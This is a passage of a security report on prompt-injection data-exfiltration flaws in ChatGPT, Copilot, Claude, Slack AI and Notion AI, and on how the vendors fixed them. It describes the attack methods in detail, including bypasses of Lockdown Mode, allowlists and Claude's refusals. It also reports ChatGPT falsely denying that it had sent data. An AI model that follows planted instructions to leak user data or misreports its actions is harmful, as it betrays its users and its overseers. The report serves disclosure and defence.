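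Separating SearchGPT from ChatGPT was a good idea, but it failed where text passed from one model to the other. Tenable had to combine several flaws to exploit it, which made the attack harder than the one in 2023, which needed only a single image. OpenAI had also made attacks harder by limiting what SearchGPT knew, and this protection would have held if ChatGPT had treated SearchGPT's summary purely as data.

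Several of the attacks still worked after OpenAI released ChatGPT 5, including a theft of private data through the Bing links. This seems to conflict with Rehberger's account of an August fix. Tenable doesn't date its tests on ChatGPT 5, so they may have come before the change, or the change may have stopped the windows.net route but not the Bing one. Tenable reports working directly with OpenAI to fix some of the seven. Its separate advisory on planting memories, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, listed no fix when it was published.

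### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

All the earlier leaks needed the user's browser or app to load something. In June 2025 the security company Radware found one that ran entirely on OpenAI's servers. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature launched that February that writes reports after spending up to half an hour reading websites and, if the user allows it, their email. An attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim asked Deep Research to research their inbox, it read the email, found an employee's name and address in another message, and opened the attacker's web page with those details in the URL.

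The user's employer could not have caught this with its own network filters, because the request left from OpenAI's computers. Nothing appeared on the user's screen either. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports no restriction like url_safe on the addresses the agent could open. For 18 months, OpenAI had been checking the links that ChatGPT displayed, but it had apparently not checked the links its agent visited as carefully.

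Radware's first attempts against Deep Research failed because the agent recognised them as malicious, and later ones worked only some of the time. The researchers succeeded when they told the agent to encode the personal details, supposedly for security, before passing them to the tool that opened the page. The tool then received a meaningless-looking string. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran, and it sells protection against such attacks. Still, OpenAI acknowledged the flaw, and Radware's account of its failed attempts makes its claim more believable.

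OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August, about seven weeks after the report, without telling Radware, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Under the new rule, ChatGPT could open links exactly as it found them but could not add anything to them. This was better than blocking one particular attack, since it stopped attackers from having ChatGPT add data to a link, however they phrased the request.

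Radware got past it with the method from December 2023. In the attack, which the company named ZombieAgent, the malicious email contained a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening them one after another, without altering any. Radware's *ZombieAgent* also describes how an attacker can handle requests that arrive out of order, by preparing a separate address for each character in each position. The 20-character password above would require 36 × 20 = 720 addresses, of which ChatGPT would open 20.

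ZombieAgent could also persist through ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat once it had read from a connected service such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then read from the service. An attacker could therefore plant a memory instructing ChatGPT to begin every reply by opening the attacker's email and carrying out whatever it contained. The safeguard was a point fix because it blocked one sequence of steps but not another that achieved the same result.

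Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, the platform that handles OpenAI's bug reports, reproduced it within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. After the fix, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT opened a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat.

Rehberger demonstrated the letter-by-letter leak twenty-one months before Radware's report, and anyone designing the rule against altering links could have read about it. OpenAI may have judged the remaining leak slow enough to tolerate for a while. That would be defensible if the stolen data were long documents, but it was a poor judgment for passwords, names and account numbers, which are short enough to steal one letter at a time.

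### The design of January 2026

OpenAI explained its new approach on 28 January 2026 in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, which begins with the weaknesses of trusted-site lists. A link can start on a trusted site and forward the visitor elsewhere, and a list strict enough to prevent this would produce so many warnings that people would click through them without thinking.

The new rule looks at the exact address. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that follows links across the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, it first compares the address with this index:

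1. If the crawler has already recorded that exact address, ChatGPT loads it.
2. If not, ChatGPT either looks for another source or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. The user decides whether to open it.

Suppose the stranger from the earlier example again tells Mara's assistant to open a page with her client's bank details at the end of the address. No crawler can have seen that address, because it did not exist until the assistant wrote it. The crawler's independence matters because, if OpenAI also added addresses from users' chats to the index, a newly written address containing private data could come to count as public.

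This rule is a fix for the whole class of attacks that leak data by writing it into a URL, and it is much more principled than the earlier fixes. The only guarantee OpenAI claims for it is that the agent will not quietly leak user-specific data "through the URL itself". The company says the rule does not make a page's content trustworthy or stop it from containing harmful instructions.

The guarantee does not cover what the choice between addresses can reveal. An attacker with ten indexed pages, one per digit, could learn an eight-digit account number from eight requests. Getting pages indexed takes time and leaves a public trace, but Rehberger points out that an ordinary blog probably has 36 indexed pages already, and that a large site could offer thousands. With 1,000 pages, the password in the table above needs only 11 requests, if the model can follow such a long list. Rehberger proposed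 that ChatGPT refuse to open the same address twice in a session. That would hamper an attacker with 36 pages, but not one who had got Radware's 720 position-specific pages indexed.

*Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, OpenAI's technical paper on the design, discusses the letter-by-letter leak, as Embrace The Red notes with approval. It is less clear whether OpenAI credits outside researchers. The January announcement names none, though it invites them to report flaws. Rehberger's review of the paper doesn't mention an acknowledgement. He would have had reason to mention one, but the omission is only weak evidence that the paper contains none.

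A later test suggests that the rule did not immediately cover every case. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers put an invented person's date of birth into a web address through ChatGPT's web tool and found it in their server's log. The log is dated 3 February, six days after OpenAI's announcement. The rule should stop a newly written address like this one. Perhaps OpenAI had not yet applied it to that tool, or the test fell under an exception, such as the one for addresses that users supply. The researchers presented the test as a demonstration and gave no success rate, so the leak was possible that day but may have been rare.

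The dates also make it less clear who prompted the design. Rehberger says the check changed around August 2025 and describes the January paper as an account of that change. If he is right, OpenAI was using its index before Radware reported ZombieAgent in September. Radware would then have shown OpenAI that the index did not cover links in emails, and the December fix would have extended it to them. That is a smaller contribution than inspiring the design, but it protected people's inboxes.

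### Ways out that avoid the link check

A link check can only stop data that leaves through links. ChatGPT can also run code, on a computer that OpenAI had set up without internet access. The security company Check Point found that this computer could still look up domain names. A lookup passes the requested name from server to server until it reaches one run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data hidden in the names. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a custom GPT posing as a doctor that leaked a patient's name and the GPT's medical assessment this way. ChatGPT said it had not sent the data anywhere when asked.

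OpenAI told Check Point that its own staff had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished the repair on 20 February 2026. Unlike the rest of the series, this case indicates that OpenAI's internal team was finding serious leaks too. Outsiders would normally learn of such a find only when they happened to report the same leak. OpenAI had an interest in saying it found the problem first, but nothing in Check Point's account contradicts it.

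In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reported another Check Point finding in the same part of ChatGPT. A planted instruction could, again without a link, make a victim's session carry out a hidden task, such as retrieving Gmail data, and pass the result to a different ChatGPT account.

### Lockdown Mode and the popup

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off many of ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. It offered the setting first to organisations, then to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the restrictions. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no request to the live site. The setting also limits or turns off images from the web, Deep Research, live connections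 to other services and file downloads, among other features. Administrators can still allow particular apps.

This is the most complete fix in the series for the whole class of attack, at least in theory. OpenAI calls it "deterministic", meaning it follows fixed rules and does not depend on a model recognising an attack. It also prevents attackers from using the choice between indexed pages to leak data, because the attacker cannot learn from a stored copy who read it. However, it removes features that many people use ChatGPT for.

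Willison (2026) welcomed the setting but concluded from it that ChatGPT without Lockdown Mode must lack robust protection against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, described Lockdown Mode as a tool for people at elevated risk, for whom the protection is worth the lost functions. That position is reasonable for a consumer product, but it means most users still rely on the link check.

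Check Point then found a way around Lockdown Mode. Since February 2026, ChatGPT had been able to preview web pages written in its code blocks. The preview ran in a sandbox, a restricted area of the browser meant to keep code away from the user's data and outside servers. ChatGPT intercepted the page's attempts to open popup windows, but the sandbox's settings still allowed popups and let them run without its restrictions. A page could reach any server by creating another frame inside itself and using that frame's popup function, which ChatGPT did not intercept.

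The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that an attacker could start the attack with a crafted prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, summarises Check Point's full report. In the older desktop app the popup needed no click, so a malicious GPT could send out the whole conversation while the user talked to it. Check Point reported no attacks on real users.

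OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point published on 5 November. The fix removed the two permissions that let popups open and escape. Check Point retested it and found that the technique no longer worked. The fix covers the whole class of attacks that use popups from the preview, because the browser now enforces a limit that the page's code can't undo, but it doesn't protect other features. A week before Check Point published, the firm Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in the same preview, which let an attacker take over an account if the victim opened a shared chat and clicked once.

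### Whether OpenAI learned

Researchers publish attacks that succeed and rarely report the ones the check blocked. The series therefore can't show how often url_safe failed, or whether it failed less often in 2026 than in 2023. It also can't show that OpenAI learned more slowly than its competitors, whose link checks may have had fewer determined testers.

Repeated failures are more informative, because selective publication can't explain why a known method worked again. OpenAI left the letter-by-letter trick available for two years after Rehberger published it. In 2024 it released the macOS app without a check that its website had, and in 2025 it released an agent with no comparable limit on where it could send data. The engineers who built the check evidently understood the danger, but the teams behind other products either did not know about the check or were not required to use it. Rehberger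 raised the same concern about the January 2026 design, because he had often seen good safeguards go unused as a security engineer.

OpenAI also learned to check exact addresses instead of trusting domains, and went from checking displayed images to checking the pages its agents open. It replaced a secret rule with a published one, so outsiders can test whether a failure comes from the rule's design or from OpenAI forgetting to apply the rule somewhere. Attacks that once needed a single image came to need prepared sets of pages or several flaws combined.

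It is harder to say how much of this came from outsiders. The ban on altering links closely fits ShadowLeak, and the December 2025 rule on links in emails fits ZombieAgent. OpenAI's warning about trusted sites that forward visitors elsewhere matches Tenable's Bing bypass, but web developers have known about the problem for years. Lockdown Mode restricts images, Deep Research and connected services, all of which outside researchers had used to steal data. But any competent internal team would have chosen to restrict the same features, because they connect ChatGPT to the outside world.

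## Microsoft 365 Copilot: flaws that were numbered and announced

Most of what outsiders know about ChatGPT's repairs comes from the researchers who reported the flaws. Microsoft also publishes its own notices of flaws. It has taken part in the CVE programme since the programme began in 1999, and its Security Response Center (MSRC) handles outside reports. Since mid-2024 it has issued CVEs even for some flaws that it repairs on its own servers. Those notices and the researchers' accounts suggest that Microsoft closed the reported leaks but repeatedly left similar ones open.

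Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files and chats, and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. A stranger can therefore get text into the prompt by sending an email.

### Invisible characters, 2024

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that mirror ordinary letters but don't appear on screen. A model can use them to hide a stolen email in a link that looks harmless.

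Rehberger reported on 17 January 2024 that Copilot would produce such text. MSRC closed the report the next day as low severity, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. He objected that the flaw would be serious as part of a longer attack, and got no reply. On 10 February he sent the longer attack, in which a malicious email made Copilot search the mailbox for other messages, hide their contents in a link and invite the user to click it. MSRC opened a case three days later. The characters worked as they had in January, but the new report showed sales figures leaving a mailbox. OpenAI likewise acted on ChatGPT's memory flaw only after he had used it to demonstrate a theft.

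Rehberger had planned to present the attack in April but agreed to wait. The attack had stopped working by 2 July, and he published in August. Microsoft's 2023 fix for Bing Chat had covered images, but this attack used links, which Copilot still displayed. Copilot now seemed to have stopped displaying them, which would block this type of attack and not just Rehberger's version. Microsoft didn't answer when he asked what it had changed, and he mentions no CVE in his account.

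### EchoLeak, 2025

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. The attack worked when a user asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the attacker's email, even if the user hadn't clicked anything or opened that email. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains that Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by writing one long email with headings on many office topics and repeating the attack instructions under each.

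Three safeguards failed in turn:

1. Microsoft ran a classifier, a model trained to flag injected instructions. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but only links in the usual markdown notation. Markdown also lets a writer put the address at the bottom of the text and refer to it by a label. Copilot left those links in, and images written the same way.
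3. The page's Content Security Policy allowed images only from listed hosts. A Teams service on that list would fetch any outside address for whoever asked.

Ravia calls this the first attack of its kind on a major AI application. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of a theft that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Willison's description seems fairer, since the image leaks of 2023 needed no click either. Aim Labs added a way to reach a victim who never pointed the assistant at anything malicious, and it also sells protection against such attacks.

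To fix the flaw, Microsoft began stripping images and label-style links from outside content before Copilot reads it, according to the case study *EchoLeak*. This makes the attack harder to deliver, but a model can still write such a link itself.

### Why a list of allowed hosts fails

Suppose Mara's vendor lets her browser load images only from the vendor's own domain. The vendor also runs a preview service on that domain, which takes any web address, fetches the page and returns a thumbnail. In the email, the stranger instructs the assistant to write an image address that starts with the preview service's address and contains the stranger's address, followed by the bank details. Mara's browser checks the host, sees that it is the vendor's domain and sends the request. The preview service then contacts the stranger's server and passes on the bank details.

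The policy covers only the connections the browser itself makes, so the browser has not violated it. In effect, the policy also allows every site that the hosts on its list will contact on request. In the 2023 Bard attack, Rehberger had to write a program that ran at an allowed address. An attacker who can use an allowed service that fetches outside pages does not need to write one.

A vendor can take such a service off the list or serve images from a domain used only for images. Making the service refuse outside addresses is harder, because previews and image searches exist to fetch them. The list that Ravia published for Copilot has 29 different entries, and 11 of them allow every subdomain of a site. To check the list properly, Microsoft would have to examine every service under sharepoint.com, teams.microsoft.com and bing.com, and repeat the check whenever a team added one.

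### Fonts and a search link

In autumn 2025 Rehberger noticed that Copilot could display small web pages inside a chat. Microsoft had removed image tags from these previews, but a page could still request a font from another server. The policy for fonts was looser than the one for images and allowed a request to his own site. In his demonstration, a user opened a shared Word document and typed "hi there", and Copilot sent one of their emails to him. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* adds that the lists of allowed sites differed between Word, Excel and other hosts, and that some entries contained what looked like employees' usernames. He concluded that the lists were too loosely controlled to serve as a security boundary.

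Varonis, a data security company, then found SearchLeak, which Microsoft fixed by June 2026. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that opened Copilot's search page with a query already entered. Copilot treated the query as instructions, searched the victim's mail and wrote an image tag containing what it found. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that a clean-up step should have turned the tag into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The request went to Bing's image search, an allowed host, which fetched the attacker's address.

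Ravia's list, public for a year by then, includes all of bing.com.

Varonis had earlier used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked on the business version. Taler advises companies to treat any allowed host that fetches addresses as a possible leak, and to clean up text before the browser displays it. Varonis doesn't say when it reported SearchLeak, so outsiders can't tell how long the fix took.

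### CoSnitch, 2026

The CoSnitch flaw affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product. Varonis reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. A link could fill in a prompt, but the user was supposed to press Enter before Copilot ran it. Varonis repeatedly asked Copilot why a link couldn't skip that step (*CoSnitch*, 2026). One refusal included the name of an undocumented setting and a claim that Microsoft had disabled it. Varonis added the setting to a link, and the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded. Chatbots can give false details about their own design, so the evidence for the flaw is that the link worked. If Copilot's description was correct, Microsoft's earlier attempt to disable the setting had failed.

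The victim then had to click only once for Copilot to read their connected accounts, such as Gmail, add the contents to a web address and open it. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to links this way in August 2025, four months before Varonis found that Copilot still did it. The flaw exposed company data only if someone had connected an account containing it, though Varonis presents the flaw as a danger to businesses.

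People were already using links that carry prompts. Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons so that assistants would remember those companies as trusted sources. The companies were promoting themselves rather than stealing, but they used the same kind of link.

The severity scores in this table are Microsoft's own.

| Finding | Reported | Fixed | Severity | Click needed |
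|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | January 2024; full attack in February | By 2 July 2024 | Low at first | Yes |
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | January 2025 | May 2025 | CVSS 9.3 | No |
| Font leak (CVE-2026-24299) | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | Critical; CVSS 5.3 | No |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Not public | By June 2026 | Critical; CVSS 6.5 | Yes |
| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | CVSS 8.8 | Yes |

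Every repair in the table took longer than the 68 days Microsoft needed to fix Bing Chat in 2023, except possibly SearchLeak, whose report date isn't public. A formal process didn't make these repairs fast, though the attacks combined several weaknesses and Copilot runs inside many more products than Bing Chat did.

### Microsoft's account of its defences

In July 2025, between EchoLeak and the font leak, Microsoft explained how it defends against indirect injection. It separates probabilistic defences, which only make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones.

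The probabilistic group includes Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft may put random markers around the text, insert a symbol between all its words, or encode the whole passage, and it tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. A classifier called Prompt Shields looks for injections that get past Spotlighting. The deterministic group includes restricting access to files and blocking known ways to send data out. Where neither group is enough, Copilot asks the user. For example, it can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact such as a leak.

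Microsoft doesn't credit anyone in the article's summary with finding the "known" exfiltration methods, but it names Rehberger, an outside researcher, in the body. Microsoft writes that it responded to his report by deterministically blocking image leaks as a class, and then took similar steps against other channels, including some untrusted links.

Microsoft also says it looks beyond each report to "the general class of issues, including variants". The later flaws cast doubt on that claim. EchoLeak relied on an allowed host that could pass data on, and a year later SearchLeak used another host from the same list. Microsoft may have reviewed the list after EchoLeak and missed Bing's image search, or it may have repaired only the Teams service. The font leak repeated a different mistake. Microsoft had blocked image tags in the preview but not the other ways a web page can request a file, much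 as Copilot's link filter had recognised one markdown notation and missed another.

CoSnitch is weaker evidence that Microsoft forgot a lesson, because Varonis reported it before SearchLeak became public. Microsoft may have had both reports in its queue at the same time. Still, the consumer product kept running prompts from links for about two months after Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in the business version. The late clean-up step in SearchLeak was a new error in this series, though web developers have known about that kind of bug for years.

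In 2026, Rehberger recommended that Microsoft check addresses against a search index, as Google and OpenAI had done. As far as he could tell, Copilot had no such check. The check would have blocked the addresses that CoSnitch produced, at least in the form Varonis used.

### When Microsoft issues a CVE

Cloud providers traditionally said nothing about flaws that customers didn't have to fix themselves. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) describes notifying only the customers who might be affected, with notices "as targeted as possible". That year, TechTarget reported Tenable's complaint that Microsoft had silently patched a cloud flaw and played down its severity.

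Microsoft changed its policy on 27 June 2024. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), it promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to do anything. The announcement credits no researcher. It cites a new rule of the CVE programme, under which a supplier should assign a CVE to a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess a risk. Complaints like Tenable's may have contributed, but they came two years earlier, and the new rule is the better-documented cause.

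Microsoft's promise covers less than the rule does, as a dispute in 2025 showed. Zack Korman, a startup's chief technology officer according to heise online's *AI assistant*, was testing Copilot's audit log, which companies use to see who has opened which file. He found that if a user asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, the log didn't record the file. Korman reported this on 4 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August.

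*Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Korman's account for Pistachio, records two reasons Microsoft gave for refusing a CVE. Microsoft first said it issues CVEs when customers need to take action. Korman replied with a link to the 2024 policy. Microsoft then said it had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

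Korman concedes that the second reason follows Microsoft's policy but argues that it doesn't follow the CVE programme's rule, and he seems to be right. Correct logging from August onwards doesn't help a hospital that relied on its July log, and the hospital can't assess its risk if nobody tells it about the flaw.

Another logging flaw shows why an announced fix may need retesting. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative event that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to record. Microsoft rated the flaw important and fixed it by October 2025. Logging for two of the four then became unreliable again, and was still unreliable in March 2026.

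The CVSS score doesn't decide whether a flaw gets a CVE number. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a Copilot flaw rated important, with a score of 7.1. It got a CVE because customers had to act, according to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26133 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) shows that Rehberger's font leak scored 5.3, but Microsoft rated it critical. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database also scored some flaws differently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that EchoLeak got 7.5 from the database and 9.3 from Microsoft. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that SearchLeak got 7.5 from the database and 6.5 from Microsoft.

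Microsoft also refused to pay for a Copilot flaw that Adam Logue reported on 15 August 2025. The attack used clickable links in diagrams, and its planted text was inspired by Microsoft's own research on detecting injections. Microsoft had trouble reproducing the flaw, confirmed it on 8 September and removed the links by 26 September. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, it refused payment because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the bounty's scope. In December it paid Rehberger for the font leak in the same product, so by then it had either changed the scope or made an exception.

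### What the list of CVEs can show

The official list is growing. HEAL Security counted three critical Copilot CVEs published on 7 May 2026, and CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records one from January with a score of 9.3. Copilot may have more flaws than it used to, since Microsoft has added memory, previews and connected accounts, and researchers have used all three in attacks. More people are also looking for flaws, and Varonis alone published three Copilot findings in 2026. The 2024 policy would have lengthened the list even without these changes. The list doesn't include how many reports Microsoft received or how many cloud flaws it rated below critical, and a reader would need both figures to separate these causes.

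Customers also can't easily check whether anyone used the flaws. Microsoft knew of no attacks that used EchoLeak, and Varonis saw none that used CoSnitch. But Copilot's audit log had gaps in 2025, and according to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, the log did not record changes to Copilot's memory.

The notices contain little detail. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes SearchLeak in one sentence about "command injection" and explains that the CVE exists "to provide further transparency". The notice for Rehberger's font leak repeats that sentence word for word, and the one for CoSnitch changes only the product's name. A customer who read all three would learn that Microsoft had fixed three serious flaws, but not that one involved fonts and another Bing. Only the accounts by Aim Labs and Varonis revealed that the route SearchLeak used to send data out was already on the allowed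 list.

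## Reports that were rejected or went unanswered

Microsoft published numbered advisories for many of the Copilot flaws it accepted, but companies have also rejected reports of working data leaks. In 2023, OpenAI declined to fix a flaw that let ChatGPT leak data through images. Several of the companies' reasons were true but did not address the reported problem. Slack, for example, correctly said that any employee can search a company's public channels, but the researchers had reported a way to steal messages from private ones.

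| Product | Reported | Company's first answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | 14 August 2024 | "Intended behavior" | The finder published within a week |
| Claude | 25 October 2025 | A model safety issue, out of scope | Accepted by 30 October; closed in Cowork by late May 2026 |
| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | Intended behaviour, or a known issue | Researchers published a working image leak in June 2026 |
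| HuggingChat | 1 December 2025 | None | The finder published |
| Notion AI | 24 December 2025 | "Not Applicable" | Fixed on the night of publication, 7 January 2026 |
| Claude Cowork's sandbox | 20 March 2026 | The attacker needs prior access to the computer | The finder published in July |

### Claude's file uploads: "model safety"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic let Claude make network requests while running code. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited Claude to a short list of domains, mostly services where programmers download software components. The first entry was Anthropic's API domain, which programs use to reach its services.

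Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains how Rehberger used that entry to steal data. Programs can store files in a customer's account through Anthropic's Files API, using an API key, a kind of password, to identify the account. Rehberger planted instructions and his own key in a document. When a user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. The network filter checked which domain Claude contacted but not whose account received the file. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, far more than fits in an image address.

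Claude often refused to carry out the instructions, especially when a key appeared in plain text. Rehberger got past these refusals by surrounding the instructions with harmless code.

He reported the flaw on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for many companies. The report was closed within an hour as a model safety issue, which was out of scope. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic changed its answer after he published. By 30 October, Anthropic had told him that such leaks were in scope and that the report had been closed because of a process error.

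The "model safety" label fits half of the attack. Claude followed instructions it should have ignored, and better training might make that rarer. But the attack also relied on a network rule that let one customer's session write to a stranger's account, which training can't change. Rehberger distinguishes safety, which protects people from accidents, from security, which protects them from adversaries. A more practical test is whether engineers can stop the theft without changing the model. Here they could, by letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, as Rehberger suggested. OpenAI had applied the same label to ChatGPT's memory flaw in 2024.

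### How long the upload path stayed open

In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent that does office work with files on the user's computer. Two days later PromptArmor published the same attack against it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In the example, a user connects a folder of property documents and uploads a Word file containing hidden text. Cowork then uploads a loan estimate with partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's account, without ever asking for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but PromptArmor also extracted customer records through Opus 4.5, which is known to resist injections better.

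Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, publicised the attack on 14 January. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that by 16 January Anthropic had confirmed plans to change how Cowork interacted with the API. Anthropic had accepted the flaw in October, launched a product for less technical users with the same flaw eleven weeks later, and announced a remedy within days of the second publication. Engineers may have started on the remedy earlier, but that would make the decision to launch without it harder to defend.

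Attackers could still use the upload path in the spring. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack by the company Oasis Security on claude.ai, the chat product where Rehberger had first found the flaw. A link filled the prompt box with an ordinary request plus instructions the user couldn't see. When the user pressed Enter, Claude searched earlier conversations for sensitive material and uploaded it. Anthropic fixed the invisible-text flaw before Oasis published on 18 March. Oasis wrote that Anthropic was still addressing the other issues, including the upload path, and kept that wording when it updated the page on 27 May.

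Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described the repair of Cowork in late May. Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the rest of the user's files. A proxy inside that machine now inspects requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the machine's own session token, so a stranger's key no longer works. Anthropic put the check there because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

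This is a class-level fix for uploads through that domain. Anthropic credits a "third-party disclosure" without naming anyone, and Willison (2026) recognised the case as the one already covered in January. The fix also does what Rehberger had proposed in October, but this is weaker evidence of outside influence than the credit, because there are few other ways to keep the domain open while blocking strangers' accounts. More broadly, Anthropic now regards an allowed domain as a "capability grant", meaning that the agent gets every function reachable there, including ones nobody considered when writing the allowlist.

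Anthropic gives no date for the repair, but it must have closed Cowork's upload path between mid-January and late May 2026, twelve weeks to seven months after Rehberger's report. It has not published a comparable statement about claude.ai. Its article describes the proxy as part of Cowork's virtual machine, while claude.ai runs code in containers on Anthropic's servers. A later, undated report, Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, still describes the uploads in the present tense and lists fixes only for the ways its attack reached the user. Oasis may have run its tests before a repair that Anthropic never announced. The upload path may also have stayed open longest in claude.ai, the product in Rehberger's original report.

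### Slack AI: "intended behavior"

Slack AI answers employees' questions by searching messages in the private channels they have joined and in all of their company's public channels, including ones they have never opened. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, an attacker with an account in the same workspace posts instructions in a public channel that has no other members. A colleague later asks Slack AI for an access key stored in a private channel. Slack AI retrieves both messages, follows the attacker's instructions, and shows an error message with a link for logging in again. The link's address contains the key, which the attacker receives if the colleague clicks. The answer cites only the private channel as its source, so the colleague has little chance of tracing the attacker's message.

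PromptArmor reported this on 14 August 2024 and answered Slack's questions on each of the next two days. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that letting any member of a workspace search its public channels was "intended behavior".

Slack's reply correctly described how the attacker's message reached Slack AI, but it didn't explain why a key from a private channel should leave the company. Slack may have misunderstood the report. It referred to PromptArmor's first video and said the information being queried there had been posted in a public channel. If so, the video was a poor demonstration. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, also found the attack "a little hard to follow".

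PromptArmor praised Slack's team for answering promptly and trying to understand the issue. But a day after submitting its report, PromptArmor announced that it would publish, and Willison was covering the disclosure by 20 August, six days after the report. That is very little time to clear up a misunderstanding about an unfamiliar kind of attack. PromptArmor hurried because Slack AI had begun reading uploaded files on 14 August. An outsider might now get instructions in through a PDF that an employee uploaded, though PromptArmor had not tested this.

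### Notion AI and Superhuman

Notion AI, which edits documents on request, saved its edits before the user approved them. PromptArmor hid instructions in a CV. When asked to update a hiring tracker from that CV, Notion AI inserted an image whose address contained the tracker's text, including salary expectations. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but the browser had already requested the image, so the text reached the site even if the user refused.

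According to the timeline in PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, the firm reported the flaw through HackerOne on 24 December 2025 and rewrote the report in a requested format the same day. On 29 December it learned that the report had been closed as "Not Applicable". It published on 7 January 2026, and Notion's staff got in touch that day. It turned out that HackerOne's reviewers had handled the report before anyone at Notion saw it. Notion had a fix for the document edits in place that night. The timeline doesn't mention a fix for an image leak that PromptArmor had also found in Notion's email drafting tool.

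The rejection is therefore weak evidence of what Notion's security team thought of the flaw, although Notion was responsible for how others screened its reports. Low Orbit Security's *Radar #17* (2026) criticises PromptArmor for allowing so little time over the holidays but credits publication with getting the flaw fixed. The dates strongly support this, since the report had been closed for nine days and Notion acted within hours of learning about it. Notion had an earlier warning about this kind of theft. Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* described how Abi Raghuram got Notion's new agents to leak a client list through their web search tool, one day after Notion released them in September 2025.

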